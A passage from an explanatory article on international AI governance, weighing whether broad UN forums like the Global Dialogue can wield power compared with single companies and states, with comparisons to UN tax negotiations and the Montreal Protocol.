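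- action against companies that escape accountability for harm
- fair global rules on data
- investment in publicly owned computing power

The principle of differentiated responsibilities could split the coalition that the campaigners want to lead. They blame a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they say control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. If duties rise with capacity, China would have some of the heaviest, but it usually speaks at the UN together with the Group of 77. A ministry that hopes for cheap Chinese models may not want to push for those duties. The Dialogue also can't commit to any of the five demands, because the resolution created it as a place for discussion.

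### Does a more inclusive forum have less control?

A sceptic could rank the decisions of 2026 by how many parties took part and find that power falls as the number rises.

| Who decided | Number taking part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on access to Mythos | One company | Immediate |
| The US government, on foreign access in June | One state | Immediate and worldwide |
| New Delhi declaration | 91 endorsers | Voluntary |
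| Global Dialogue | People from nearly 170 states | Discussion and a summary |

There are good reasons for this pattern. The Center on International Cooperation says the Dialogue's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder and pulls the result towards the least that everyone can accept. Powerful states also have little reason to give authority to a body where others can outvote them. The founding resolution is consistent with this, since it passed by consensus, gave the Panel no power to prescribe, excluded military AI and limited the Dialogue to two days a year.

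The UN tax negotiations show the risk of trying to strengthen the UN's role by majority vote. Many developing countries thought an OECD agreement divided the right to tax multinational companies unfairly, so they started negotiations on a UN tax convention. Oweke sees the same motive behind the push for a UN role in AI. But the United States walked out of the tax negotiations in February 2025. The other governments can still write a treaty, but it would not bind the United States, where most of the largest technology companies are based.

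Small forums don't always make binding rules, however. The G7's AI code is as voluntary as UNESCO's recommendation. Universal forums do have some power, since the Assembly appointed the Panel over the objection of the United States, the leading country in AI. But the appointment required nothing of the United States, so it tested the Assembly much less than a vote to restrict American models would have.

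Trinidad and Tobago will soon have a vote on the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members can make decisions that bind every state. The Council can also discuss military uses of AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue must leave out. Trinidad and Tobago can't force a resolution through, because any of the five permanent members can veto it, but its delegates will take part in the drafting and its vote can count toward the nine a resolution needs.

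The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best evidence against the sceptic. About two dozen governments signed it at first, including those of the main producers, and every UN member has since joined. The treaty is binding, and it worked. It penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the chemicals with them, and a fund created in 1990 pays the extra costs of poorer members. A few companies in a few countries made most of the chemicals, much as a few companies now build frontier AI. The comparison is limited because chemical companies could sell substitutes, while nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable AI model.

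The number of members matters less than whether the forum can offer something states want or withhold something they need. For AI, that would mean chips, models or money, and American and Chinese companies control most of the chips and models. An agreement with that kind of leverage would probably have to start with the American and Chinese governments and open to others later, as the ozone treaty did. Poorer countries' position in that treaty improved when the producers needed China and India, which refused to join without financial help. Developing countries got half of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs the treaty's fund. Small islands are eligible for those seats and for the money, though their signatures alone would hardly have won such terms.
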